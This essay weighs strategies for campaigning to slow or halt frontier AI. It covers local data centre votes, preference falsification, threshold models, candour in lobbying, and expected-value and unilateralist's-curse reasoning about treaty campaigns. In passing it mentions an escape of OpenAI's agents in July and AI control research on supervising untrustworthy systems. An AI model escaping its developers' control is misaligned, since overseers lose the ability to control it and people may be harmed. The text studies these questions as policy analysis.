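Local votes on data centres were more lopsided than anything else on the ballot. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. But a vote against a data centre is not necessarily a vote for slower AI. Residents may dislike the noise or water use, or worry about electricity bills, without objecting to the AI work done there.

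Data centres were unpopular well before the autumn. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed building more of them in their area and 21% supported it. On their own, these figures are weak evidence of how people view frontier AI, because people also oppose prisons and airports near their homes.

One poll does suggest that part of the anger is about AI. The AI Policy Institute asked whether people would rather ban local data centres or allow them without any AI rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, with protection for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%. Those rules would do nothing about noise or water, so about a fifth of the sample seems to have been objecting to unregulated AI, or to losing their jobs to it. But those people would accept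 a data centre if AI were regulated, so the result offers little support to campaigners for a pause.

Stopping local construction may not slow frontier AI much. Shares in AI companies fell sharply after the election, but Praveen Agrawal, a banking executive quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, thought that capacity already under construction would keep new models coming through 2028. He expected curbs to matter more for later projects. The bill for a national moratorium on data centres, which moderate Democrats had ridiculed, had not become law.

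### Which verdicts of "impossible" have aged badly?

Several confident predictions about slowing AI now look wrong. Steven Byrnes thought the promise of cures and jobs would turn voters against limits. Voters do like cures, but most also want slower AI, and concern about jobs is one of their main reasons. Alessandro Perilli, who signed the pause letter, doubted that the leading developers would let critics get in their way. By late 2026, the heads of two leading companies were asking for a slower pace, and one of those companies had cancelled a major release.

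Calls for a halt have also gained mainstream supporters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to a Democratic president, and Mike Mullen, a former leader of the US armed forces. In late November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress's top priority must be to rein in AI companies, "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. One congresswoman can't pass a law, but a demand that sitting members of Congress make in public is no longer completely outside the Overton window.

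Governments' views matter most, and no government is known to have adopted a binding slowdown of frontier AI by late November 2026. Leicht's doubt that such a measure could get sixty votes in the Senate is as reasonable as when he wrote it, even though Democrats will control the chamber. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about AI regulation in general. He has an interest in saying so, but his vote arithmetic is sound. Trump could also veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and then two-thirds of the Senate. Maxime Fournes's plan to offer Trump a Nobel Peace Prize may sound laughable, but it does target the person whose support would matter most.

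The failed predictions were mostly about what people would be willing to say, while the one that hasn't failed is about what governments will do. Critics who assumed that speech and government action would go together were too pessimistic about public support and company leaders, and campaigners who assume this now are probably too optimistic about Congress. A poll or a resignation can change what people say within a week, but passing a law requires getting past everyone who can block it.

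Much of the change also came from events that campaigners didn't control, above all the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. People who fear losing control of AI had been predicting incidents of that general kind for years, though a critic can fairly say that nobody in 2023 could have counted on one. If they believed those predictions, they should also have expected the politics to change, and a proposal that had no chance before an alarming incident might have had some chance after one. Anyone judging whether a proposal is feasible therefore has to specify the audience, the time frame and the events they assume will happen first.

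## What does it cost to keep an unpopular view quiet?

The well-poisoning objection is that calls to slow AI could harm other people's safety work, but keeping quiet has drawbacks too. An advocate who wants a halt may ask a legislator only for incident reporting. She gets her meeting, but he doesn't learn that any sensible person wants a halt, and he may feel deceived if he later finds out that she does.

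### Common views that look rare

The economist Timur Kuran calls part of this problem preference falsification. In his definitions, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a person's private preference is what she would express "in the absence of social pressures", and her public preference is the one she conveys to others. She falsifies her preference when she chooses to convey one that differs from her private preference. If enough people do this, a common view looks rare, which gives everyone who holds it another reason to hide it.

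When people stop hiding an unpopular view, it can seem to have appeared suddenly. In his review of Kuran's book, the philosopher Lomasky particularly praises its analysis of the abrupt collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe.

People who want to slow AI have had reasons to hide that view. The insiders Leahy and Gabe describe keep quiet to protect their credibility, and Katja Grace found the subject close to taboo among people who worried about AI. Some politicians may be hiding similar views. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) reports that members of Congress had privately praised the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that none would yet endorse it publicly.

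Social pressure also affects private praise, though, because few people tell an author to his face that his book is silly. People have warned Soares that elected officials may be saying what they think their supporters want to hear. A congressman could exaggerate his fear of AI over dinner with Soares and play it down on television, and neither statement would reveal what he thinks.

### A hundred people in a square

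In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a crowd's behaviour may reveal little about the people in it. His main example is a riot in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before he will. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

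If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so no one joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker.

The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

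r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60% have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone still standing aside needs to see more people join first.

These jumps don't depend on evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about four people. If it is 13, virtually everyone joins, even though the average threshold is still 25.

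Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* connects this model to Kuran's idea by ranking people by how many open dissidents each would need to see before admitting their own dissent. The same could apply to publicly calling for AI to slow down. If only one legislator in a hundred does so, the other 99 may disagree with her, or several may agree but be waiting for a second legislator to speak. Low visible support is therefore weak evidence that few people agree.

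One person's candour therefore usually achieves nothing, but occasionally achieves a great deal. In the second crowd, if either person with a threshold of 2 had joined one step early, the other 98 would have followed. But if nobody had a threshold of 3 either, that person would have brought in only one more. People in the square can't see each other's thresholds, so they can't know beforehand which kind of crowd they are in.

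Campaigners should be careful with this model, because it also undermines evidence of high support. The person with threshold 99 joined only because everyone else had, so not everyone in a full square is an enthusiast. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, they may have held that view for years, or they may have found it awkward to disagree.

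In the simple version of the model, people also never leave the crowd, and a larger crowd never puts anyone off. This isn't always true in politics. For example, a Republican who would have joined ten fellow Republicans in asking for a slowdown may refuse to join ten Democrats.

Low expressed support for a view is better evidence that few people hold it when they can answer in private, as in a secret ballot or an anonymous poll. In anonymous polls, slowing AI has much more public support than its critics expected, although voters prefer mandatory safety rules to a pause. Senators don't usually answer such polls, so their silence is harder to interpret.

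Silence is also stronger evidence of a person's views when speaking carries little risk. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they join than teachers with tenure do. By the same reasoning, silence about slowing AI would be more informative from retired legislators and tenured professors than from junior think tank staff. Silence also becomes more informative as more people speak. The heads of leading AI companies have now asked for a slower pace, so a legislator who wants one has plenty of respectable company. If he is still silent in a year, he is probably indifferent or opposed.

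### What a mild request suggests

Silence can also mislead the listener about the danger. If a doctor thinks you are having a heart attack but only advises you to eat more vegetables, you will reasonably conclude that you aren't having one. A legislator who hears only a request for incident reports may similarly conclude that AI is about as dangerous as other things companies file reports about.

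Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this inference could be. Suppose the legislator starts out thinking that an advocate is equally likely to expect a catastrophe or to see only modest risks. He believes that 80% of those who see modest risks would ask for incident reporting alone, but only 20% of those who expect a catastrophe would. If she asks for incident reporting alone, he should lower his estimate of the chance that she expects a catastrophe from 50% to 20%, so her request for a safety law would have made him less worried.

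She could correct the impression by saying that she would prefer a halt but still thinks incident reporting is worth having. People often do this. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that someone who wants to end most carbon emissions can also support solar subsidies.

An advocate who keeps an unpopular view quiet may be found out. Much of the discussion about AI risk takes place on public forums, and the Stanford Review searched old forum accounts for its attack on AI safety groups. An advocate for incident reporting may have written in 2023 that all frontier development should stop. If she has since denied it, a hostile reporter who finds the post has a much better story. Soares also thinks that an advocate who has talked to a politician only about bioweapons may exasperate him if she comes back a year later to say that everyone is going to die.

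If she is candid from the start, opponents can still use the quotation against her right away, but they can't add that she was hiding something.

### Soares's case for plain speech

Soares thinks that people who fear extinction from AI should say so plainly and often, especially if they work in policy. He argues that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they will treat the subject as embarrassing if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious danger that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies also acknowledge.

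Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official already held the view they were keeping from him, and replied that he had bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping everyone out, which he said could begin within three years.

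Soares also cites the response to his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. Most authors could expect a much worse response from strangers. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment, and endorsing a book doesn't require anyone to vote for anything. One reader who agreed with Soares's general advice also thought that he and Yudkowsky had probably selected the strongest comments.

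Soares's most contentious example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction explicitly and ask for rules strong enough to address it. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and he thought it was "fishy" to warn that everyone might die and then ask for annual reports. His description leaves out the bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement, which fit the warning much better than annual reports alone.

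The hardest reply to answer came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. He asked which of the bill's opponents would have supported it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had no strong view on whether a blunter bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation.

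Later events support Soares's friend's view of how to pass a bill. Three months after Soares published his essay, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the earlier bill. Soares could reasonably reply that a law can pass and still do little to prevent extinction. But anyone who wants incident reporting for its own sake has reason to prefer the friend's advice.

Another participant gave a reason for silence other than cowardice. He thought the risk was nearer 25% than 90%, and he could imagine many ways in which a coalition to stop AI would make things worse. He compared himself to an Iranian leftist deciding whether to announce that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. The regime was ridiculous, but what replaced it mattered more. "Stop" would not be a candid summary of a view as complicated as his. He accepted that he had sometimes erred toward saying too little, and he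 now tries to say more often that he wishes people just wouldn't build such systems.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blames plain speakers for a backlash. He argues that during the earlier wave of concern about AI, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made polarisation inevitable. Soares accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash, but says he is defending frank content, which people can deliver politely. Later that year, Amodei made his own call for a slowdown, which was polite and full of argument, and the White House still attacked effective altruists.

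### Can anyone plan the Overton window?

People who stay quiet often say they are waiting until politicians are ready. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that nobody can predict political readiness well enough to plan around it. You would have to know who will repeat your words, how opponents will twist them, what each audience will infer about your allies, and how all these people will react to each other. The plan is also impossible to refute, since people can always say the time isn't right yet.

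The essay's main example is effective altruism. For years, many of its members feared extinction from AI but spoke publicly about milder dangers, to build credibility first. Then the technology improved, the public quickly became interested, and people outside the movement began to talk about extinction without the preparation the movement had thought necessary. By then the movement had become used to hedging, just when people wanted to hear its views. The essay concedes that building credibility probably helped, and that its own account is the kind of tidy, after-the-fact explanation it warns against.

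Caution may still have been right at the time. Someone who worked on an AI report written mostly in 2023 recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction". He thought pushing harder then would have backfired, but that by 2025 whole government offices took the subject seriously. Shlegeris attributes nearly all of that change to better AI systems. Soares gives more credit to blunt people who kept visiting Congress, and says staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023. If Soares is right, the cautious people depended on others to find out when caution was no longer necessary.

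The essay's example of the opposite mistake is a problem for Soares's argument. In 2020, American activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police", partly to make milder reforms look moderate. Republicans attached it to every Democrat they could, and the milder reforms suffered by association. The essay blames the activists for being strategic, but opponents would have used the slogan just as readily if every activist had meant it, as many did. This looks like a real case of a demand poisoning the well. The radical flank experiments could not detect this kind of harm because they included no opponents.

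### The case for moderation

Shlegeris makes a different case for moderate work, one that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. He spends most of his time looking for cheap measures that AI companies could take to reduce risk. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he argues that this keeps him intellectually honest, because he has to persuade people who know a lot about AI. They notice when he bluffs and attack the weak parts of his arguments, so he has to find better arguments or change his mind.

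A mass campaign has to win over people who know little about AI and won't give it much time. Its organisers therefore spend their time thinking about what will attract attention. They have to sound confident, and caveats make them less persuasive. They also need allies who joined for other reasons. Shlegeris thinks radicals often become careless as a result and repeat slogans to support their side.

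Moderates also find out sooner whether they are making progress. Shlegeris makes specific requests and can see whether a company carries them out, while a campaigner may wait years to discover that a politician who promised full support didn't mean it. Making small requests also forces Shlegeris to learn how each company works, which someone trying to shut them all down may never bother to do. And he can say harsh things privately to the people who need to hear them, without worrying about how strangers will quote him.

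Shlegeris offers some evidence of results. Several companies are researching or planning to use AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. A sceptic thought the basic ideas were obvious and the companies would have tried them anyway. Shlegeris agreed that the ideas were fairly obvious but thought his group's work on them had made a big difference to the companies' plans.

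He doesn't think the argument shows that moderates have the better strategy. He welcomes many radical projects and says his categories may be misleading. He also thinks that working inside an AI company can seriously distort a person's judgement.

### Replies to Shlegeris

Some readers objected to the labels. One said "radical" marks people as outsiders. Another thought the word implies the danger is exaggerated, since few people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed it was about to kill them. Suggested replacements included "marginalists" and "reformers". These names are fairer, but they wouldn't change Shlegeris's argument, which is about the people someone has to persuade.

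A better objection is that Shlegeris conflates the size of a request with the audience for it. Someone could make a very large request to a very well-informed audience, for example by trying to persuade Anthropic's leaders or a small group of national security officials that all frontier development should stop. Conversely, a campaigner could collect a million signatures for incident reporting, which is a much smaller request. Shlegeris admits that he mostly treated being a moderate and talking to AI companies as the same thing.

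Experts may be less useful as critics of large requests, though. A participant who had worked at a large company said big changes there depend much more on alliances than on technical details. Anyone who wants Anthropic to stop will probably have to build a faction, and then face some of the same temptations as a street campaigner.

Others thought informed audiences could mislead people too. Company staff will correct an advocate's mistakes about their systems, but they may also teach him to accept constraints they consider fixed, such as having to keep up with competitors. And the more he likes them, the harder it is for him to believe they are doing something terrible. One reader compared this to regulators who become too friendly with the industries they regulate. Someone replied that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who usually aren't the ones doing the harm.

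Shlegeris's questions may also be easier to answer, since it is easier to learn whether a company will adopt a cheap safeguard than whether a treaty would prevent extinction. If so, he gets good feedback partly because of the problem he chose, and a radical who switched to working on cheap safeguards would get better answers to a less important question.

In the angriest reply, Yudkowsky said that "moderates" at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had once put human-level AI at around 2050 because they wanted to sound reasonable. Other readers answered that he had misdated the forecast, that it had also given about a 25% chance by 2040, and that he had misdescribed a second report. He accepted the corrections to the date and the second report. The exchange supports Shlegeris's view that informed critics keep people honest, but it also shows that a radical can have such critics.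 Another reader pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods. That seems to describe Shlegeris, who writes in the same essay that AI companies are "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

### Lying, not volunteering, and asking for less

People who argue about candour often treat three different choices as one. Suppose our advocate for incident reporting privately wants a halt, and the legislator asks whether she does.

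If she says no, she is lying. This is a clear case of preference falsification, with all the harms described above. The legislator counts one supporter too few, underestimates the danger, and has good reason to distrust her if he finds out. He may then suspect other advocates of hiding their aims too, which could hurt their work and cause the well-poisoning her lie was meant to prevent.

If he never asks and she never mentions it, she hasn't lied. People don't have to tell every acquaintance all their opinions, and a thirty-minute meeting about incident reporting doesn't leave time for many. But he still counts one supporter too few, and he may take her mild request as a sign that the danger is mild. Whether he would feel deceived depends on what she let him assume. If she said that incident reporting would deal with the problem, he would have a legitimate complaint.

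She could also tell him that she would prefer a halt but doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon, and that she works on incident reporting because it would help in the meantime. Soares explicitly allows for making a smaller request this way, without hiding the larger one. In his example, an advocate tells a senator what she believes, adds that he doesn't have to agree, and offers to work with him where their interests overlap. Shlegeris does much the same when he asks companies for cheap safeguards and writes publicly about how badly he thinks they are behaving.

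The third choice takes her working hours away from the campaign for a halt, which may be a serious loss if most of the talented people who want a halt make the same choice. It also risks letting the legislator's opinion of people who want a halt affect his view of incident reporting. If she thinks this legislator would end the meeting on learning that she wants a halt, she can leave the subject alone, but she should have a truthful answer ready in case he asks.

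## When is it right to reject a low-probability plan because of its reputational cost?

An advocate who is open about wanting a halt to AI development still has to decide whether to campaign for one. A campaign can be well worth trying even if it would probably fail and would annoy influential people, though critics of pause campaigns often stop after arguing those two points. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe may justify a fairly large chance of embarrassing allies, so the decision requires a rough estimate of both chances.

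### Weighing the gain against the damage

A group considering a campaign for an international treaty to halt frontier AI would need to estimate the quantities below. "Risk" means the chance of an AI catastrophe, so averting 20 percentage points could mean cutting that chance from 30% to 10%. The values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of success that the campaign adds | 1% or 0.1% |
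| V | Risk averted if the treaty succeeds | 20 points |
| W | Risk that other efforts avert, on average | 3 points |
| q | Chance that the campaign harms those efforts | 30% |
| d | Share of their value lost if it does | 10% |
| b | Chance that the campaign helps those efforts | 0 |
| h | Share of value they gain if it does | 0 |

The campaign is worth running if

pV > (qd − bh)W.

The left side is the risk the campaign averts on average, and the right side is the average damage it does to everyone else's work, minus any help it gives that work. Here the damage is 0.3 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.09 points. A treaty would avert 20 points, so the break-even p is 0.09 / 20 = 0.45%. A campaign that adds a 1% chance of a treaty averts 0.2 points on average, more than twice the damage, so the group should go ahead. One that adds 0.1% averts only 0.02 points, so the group should drop it.

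If the campaign also has a 20% chance of making other efforts 10% more valuable, the net damage falls to 0.03 points and the break-even chance to 0.15%. The plan's 0.1% chance of success is still below break-even, though not by much.

Here, p is how much the campaign raises the chance of a treaty, which people easily mistake for the chance that a treaty happens. If a treaty has a 5% chance without the campaign and a 5.2% chance with it, p is 0.2 percentage points.

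V has to be the treaty's net reduction in risk. If a halt would raise the risk, perhaps by giving the lead to a less careful country, V is negative and the campaign fails the test regardless of its effect on anyone's reputation. Treaties can also collapse. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a treaty had a two-in-three chance of holding, and would avert 30 points of risk if it held and none if it collapsed, V would be 20.

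### Which estimates change the verdict

Changing one or two of the invented values is often enough to reverse the decision:

| Change to the first example | Break-even p | Plan adding 1% | Plan adding 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | Run | Drop |
| Treaty averts 5 points, not 20 | 1.8% | Drop | Drop |
| Other efforts avert 15 points, not 3 | 2.25% | Drop | Drop |
| Harm is likely and large (q = 80%, d = 30%) | 3.6% | Drop | Drop |
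| Harm is unlikely and slight (q = 10%, d = 5%) | 0.075% | Run | Run |
| Help is as likely and as large as harm | 0 | Run | Run |

A campaign that is certain to fail is still worth running if it helps other safety efforts more than it harms them. The experiments on radical flanks don't rule this out, so low odds of a treaty may sometimes be a poor reason to reject a campaign for one.

The break-even chance is (qd − bh) × W/V, so it depends heavily on W/V, the value of other efforts relative to the treaty. Two people can agree about how much a senator would dislike a treaty and still disagree about the campaign. Nate Soares, for instance, expects that people who use AI systems to help make AI safe will probably settle on wrong answers. Someone who thinks most current safety work will fail would set W close to zero, and so won't be persuaded by warnings that a campaign could damage that work.

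Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort to prevent one. The 68-point gap is an upper limit on V by his estimates, because people would presumably make some effort even without a treaty. Greenblatt also thought that most work should go into plans that rely on AI companies' own staff and leaders, which suggests a high W. With V at 40 and W at 20, the break-even chance would be 1.5%, over three times the original figure, even though the treaty is now worth twice as much.

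A very high V doesn't justify every low-probability plan, either. No plan can avert more than 100 percentage points of risk, so a one-in-a-million chance of success is worth at most 0.0001 points. Almost any damage to other groups would outweigh that.

### Plans that need several lucky breaks

*AI 2040: Plan A* is an example of an ambitious plan that its own supporters consider unlikely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries could audit. They would then develop AI only as fast as they safely could.

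Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects responses to Plan A, including one from Marius Hobbhahn, whose first thought was that "too many low probability things have to go right". If five things have to go right and each has a 40% chance, the chance of all five is about 1%. He later decided that he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan.

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the five steps are independent, and in politics they seldom are. A frightening incident could make Washington, Beijing and the voters more willing at the same time. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an incident that makes each step 80% likely, and that otherwise each is about 36% likely. Each step still has about a 40% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to nearly 4%.

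Plans can also partly succeed. Greenblatt said that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but was worth pushing for, partly because incomplete versions would still help. If a campaign adds a 1% chance of a full treaty worth 20 points and a 5% chance of a weaker agreement worth 4, each adds 0.2 points of expected benefit, so counting only the full treaty misses half the total. Soares doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development.

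Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance, so the rule can't be used to settle cases near the break-even point. It is more useful for finding which estimate people disagree about. It also applies to technical research, and as Grace argued, ambitious research projects should be judged the same way as ambitious treaties.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule's averages can hide a link between a plan's chance of success and how badly the world needs it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe. The treaty averts 38 points if it is hard and 2 if it is easy, while other efforts avert 0.5 and 5.5, so the averages are still 20 and 3. But alarming incidents are more likely if AI is hard to make safe, so suppose the campaign adds a 2% chance of a treaty in that case and nothing otherwise. The campaign then averts 0.38 points on average instead of 0.2.

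The damage may also depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, people who called for a halt will look foolish, and modest efforts, which are worth most in that case, will lose the most. With a 50% chance of harm in the easy case and 10% in the hard one, the average damage rises from 0.09 to 0.14 points. The campaign is still the better choice, by a wider margin than before, because the treaty is worth most in the hard case, where modest efforts are worth least.

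How long the damage lasts also matters. A scandal that halves the value of other groups' work for two years out of ten reduces its total value by about 10%, if the work is equally valuable every year. If those two years include the only session in which Congress might pass an AI law, the loss could be far larger. If a political party turned against the whole field permanently, the damage would be greater still, and d would have to be much larger than 10%.

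A failed request can also make later requests easier or harder. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. If a failed campaign raises the chance of a later treaty by half a percentage point, that averts another 0.1 percentage points of risk, enough to cancel the original damage. But if years pass without a catastrophe and legislators remember the warnings as a false alarm, the chance of a later treaty could fall by the same amount, roughly doubling the damage.

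A group could wait for a better moment to ask for a treaty. Suppose that asking now adds a 1% chance of getting one, and asking after a serious incident would add 5%. If legislators had refused once, they would be less receptive, so asking again after the incident would add only 2%. If r is the chance that such an incident happens while a treaty could still help, asking twice adds about 1% + 2r%, and waiting adds 5r%. Waiting is better only if r is more than a third. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years will often put r below that, because the incident might come too late or be the catastrophe itself.

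While waiting, advocates can still write a treaty and work out how inspectors would verify it. This work carries little reputational risk because it involves little publicity. However, a president in a crisis is more likely to choose a plan that he has heard of.

Finally, V and W measure only catastrophic risk, so the formula leaves out other harms, such as a campaign making it harder to pass a law against biased hiring software. Anyone who cares about both kinds of harm has to decide how much weight to give each.

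### When the most optimistic group decides

So far, we have assumed that one group makes the estimates and the decision. In practice, any of several groups could launch the campaign without the others' consent, and it might harm all of them. Suppose five groups estimate its net effect, in hundredths of a percentage point of risk averted, as −22, −16, −10, −5 and +3. The average, −10, happens to be correct. The four groups with negative estimates decide against the campaign, but the group that estimated +3 runs it.

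No one in this example was selfish or reckless, and collectively the groups got the answer right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Their real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

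In their model, each group's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each group has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the plan is good. The chance that at least one of N groups makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^N.

That comes to about 50% for four groups and 82% for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues propose discussion as the first remedy. Groups that share their evidence may find out why they disagree, although discussion can't resolve some disagreements.

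A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the plan is probably worth if every other group has considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad plans are equally common, two groups do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. Few campaigners have estimates precise enough to apply these thresholds, but they can at least wait until a plan looks clearly better than doing nothing.

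Or the groups can agree on who decides, an approach Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might hold a vote, or each group might act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism.

The result of a vote depends on who can take part. If only groups able to run a national campaign can vote, the result will favour campaigning, because groups that thought it a bad idea never built the means to do it. Moderate groups have a good claim to a vote because a campaign could damage their reputations, and the public arguably has one too, since their lives are at stake.

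The unilateralist's curse fits AI campaigns only partly. In the model, a plan has the same value whoever carries it out, but a treaty petition from Nobel laureates would have different effects from one by an unknown group. The model also attributes all the harm to the first group to act. PauseAI has been asking for a treaty for years, so the next group has to worry only about the extra damage it would add. If legislators already associate AI safety with calls for a halt, that group's restraint will protect others very little.

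Society also has ways of stopping bad ideas. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should usually pass it on, because later trials are there to catch them. A bad treaty would similarly have to survive negotiators, committees and a Senate vote. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, new technologies and areas with little regulation, and he places future AI in all three categories. But he is writing about building risky things, whereas a campaign only asks a government to act. Even if the legislature rejects a foolish treaty, the campaign for it may already have annoyed people.

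### When the most cautious group decides

History gives more support to unilateral action than the model does. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would probably have voted against releasing them. To explain this record, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, or that people used to be so deferential that some extra rashness did good.

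The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people already have many reasons to conform, such as loyalty, fear of punishment and the need for money, so a general rule in favour of conformity would mostly hold back progress. Anyone who wants to stop a plan should point to specific harms. This seems right for calls to slow AI, which many people in the field were already reluctant to make.

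A commenter on the essay, whose advice was to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," added that a majority view may be weaker evidence than it looks. If most people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is little more evidence than the guru's opinion alone. If nine of ten safety groups oppose a campaign, it matters whether they reached that view separately or heard it from the same funder.

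Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem, because one group's mistaken objection could block a worthwhile campaign. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If a campaign's true value is +1 and four groups must all approve it, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. With ten groups, the chance is 82%.

A rule that nobody may campaign if another safety group objects would therefore give the decision to the most timid group. A single dominant funder is less of a problem in the model, because one judge wrongly blocks a campaign only about 16% of the time. But if any one of the funder's four trustees can block a grant, the figure goes back to about 50%. Wrongly blocking a campaign is also harder to notice than running a harmful one, which may visibly anger senators.

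A majority vote avoids both problems if the voters judge independently. Where a vote is impractical, a group should take objections from several independent sources seriously but shouldn't let one nervous ally stop a plan.

### When a critic can ask a group to drop its plan

Reputational damage is a good enough reason to reject a plan if the damage outweighs the likely gain and the critic can meet four conditions:

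1. The critic can name the audience that would turn against other groups.
2. There is a traceable route from the campaign to those groups.
3. Some evidence suggests that the damage would be large enough to matter.
4. No cheaper change to the plan would prevent most of it.

A claim about reputational cost has to name an audience before anyone can check it. "People will think we're crazy" doesn't, but if the claim is "The committee chair will drop our bill if this group testifies," someone can ask her staff. Each step between people noticing a campaign and another group being harmed also has to happen. For example, a campaign in one country may never reach the officials that a moderate group in another country depends on.

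Critics seldom say how much damage they expect. In the first example, the plan that adds 1% is a net loss only if it reduces the value of other efforts by more than about 6.7% on average. A critic would have to believe, for instance, that the campaign had a one-in-three chance of reducing the value of every other effort by more than a fifth. Several legislators dropping modest bills and blaming the campaign would be much better evidence of this than one cancelled meeting, which isn't enough to show it.

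Leicht's case does well on the first two conditions but is weaker on size, because it rests mostly on predictions. He also proposes some less drastic changes. He wants both funders and training programmes to stay out of movement-building, and mentions MATS, which helps people start careers in AI safety and had begun to train some of them for movement-building. If keeping these groups separate from the movement worked, much of his argument against other people building one would no longer apply, though his worries about astroturfing and the movement's own demands would remain.

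A campaign may do damage even if no one has found evidence of it. A group that can't estimate the damage should start with the changes that require it to give up the least, and look for evidence before doing anything hard to undo.

### Changing the plan instead

The same request may do less harm if someone else makes it. Grace lists ordinary ways to slow AI, including persuading funders to stop paying for risky research, getting companies to agree on when they would delay a release, and writing precautions for specific future situations. She notes that different people are best placed to do each, and that others can talk to them. A retired general may get a better hearing on a treaty than a protester would, and legislators are less likely to associate him with a charity that wants incident reporting.

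Separate organisations can also help, though officials who read donor lists will be satisfied only if the funding is separate too.

A group can also ask for the plan in stages. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a global pause was infeasible and wanted governments to begin by monitoring computing power, enforcing existing laws against AI systems, and committing to build an international regime. Supporters of a treaty would need much of this anyway. Alexander has similarly recommended grants for technology that would let two countries check each other's data centres.

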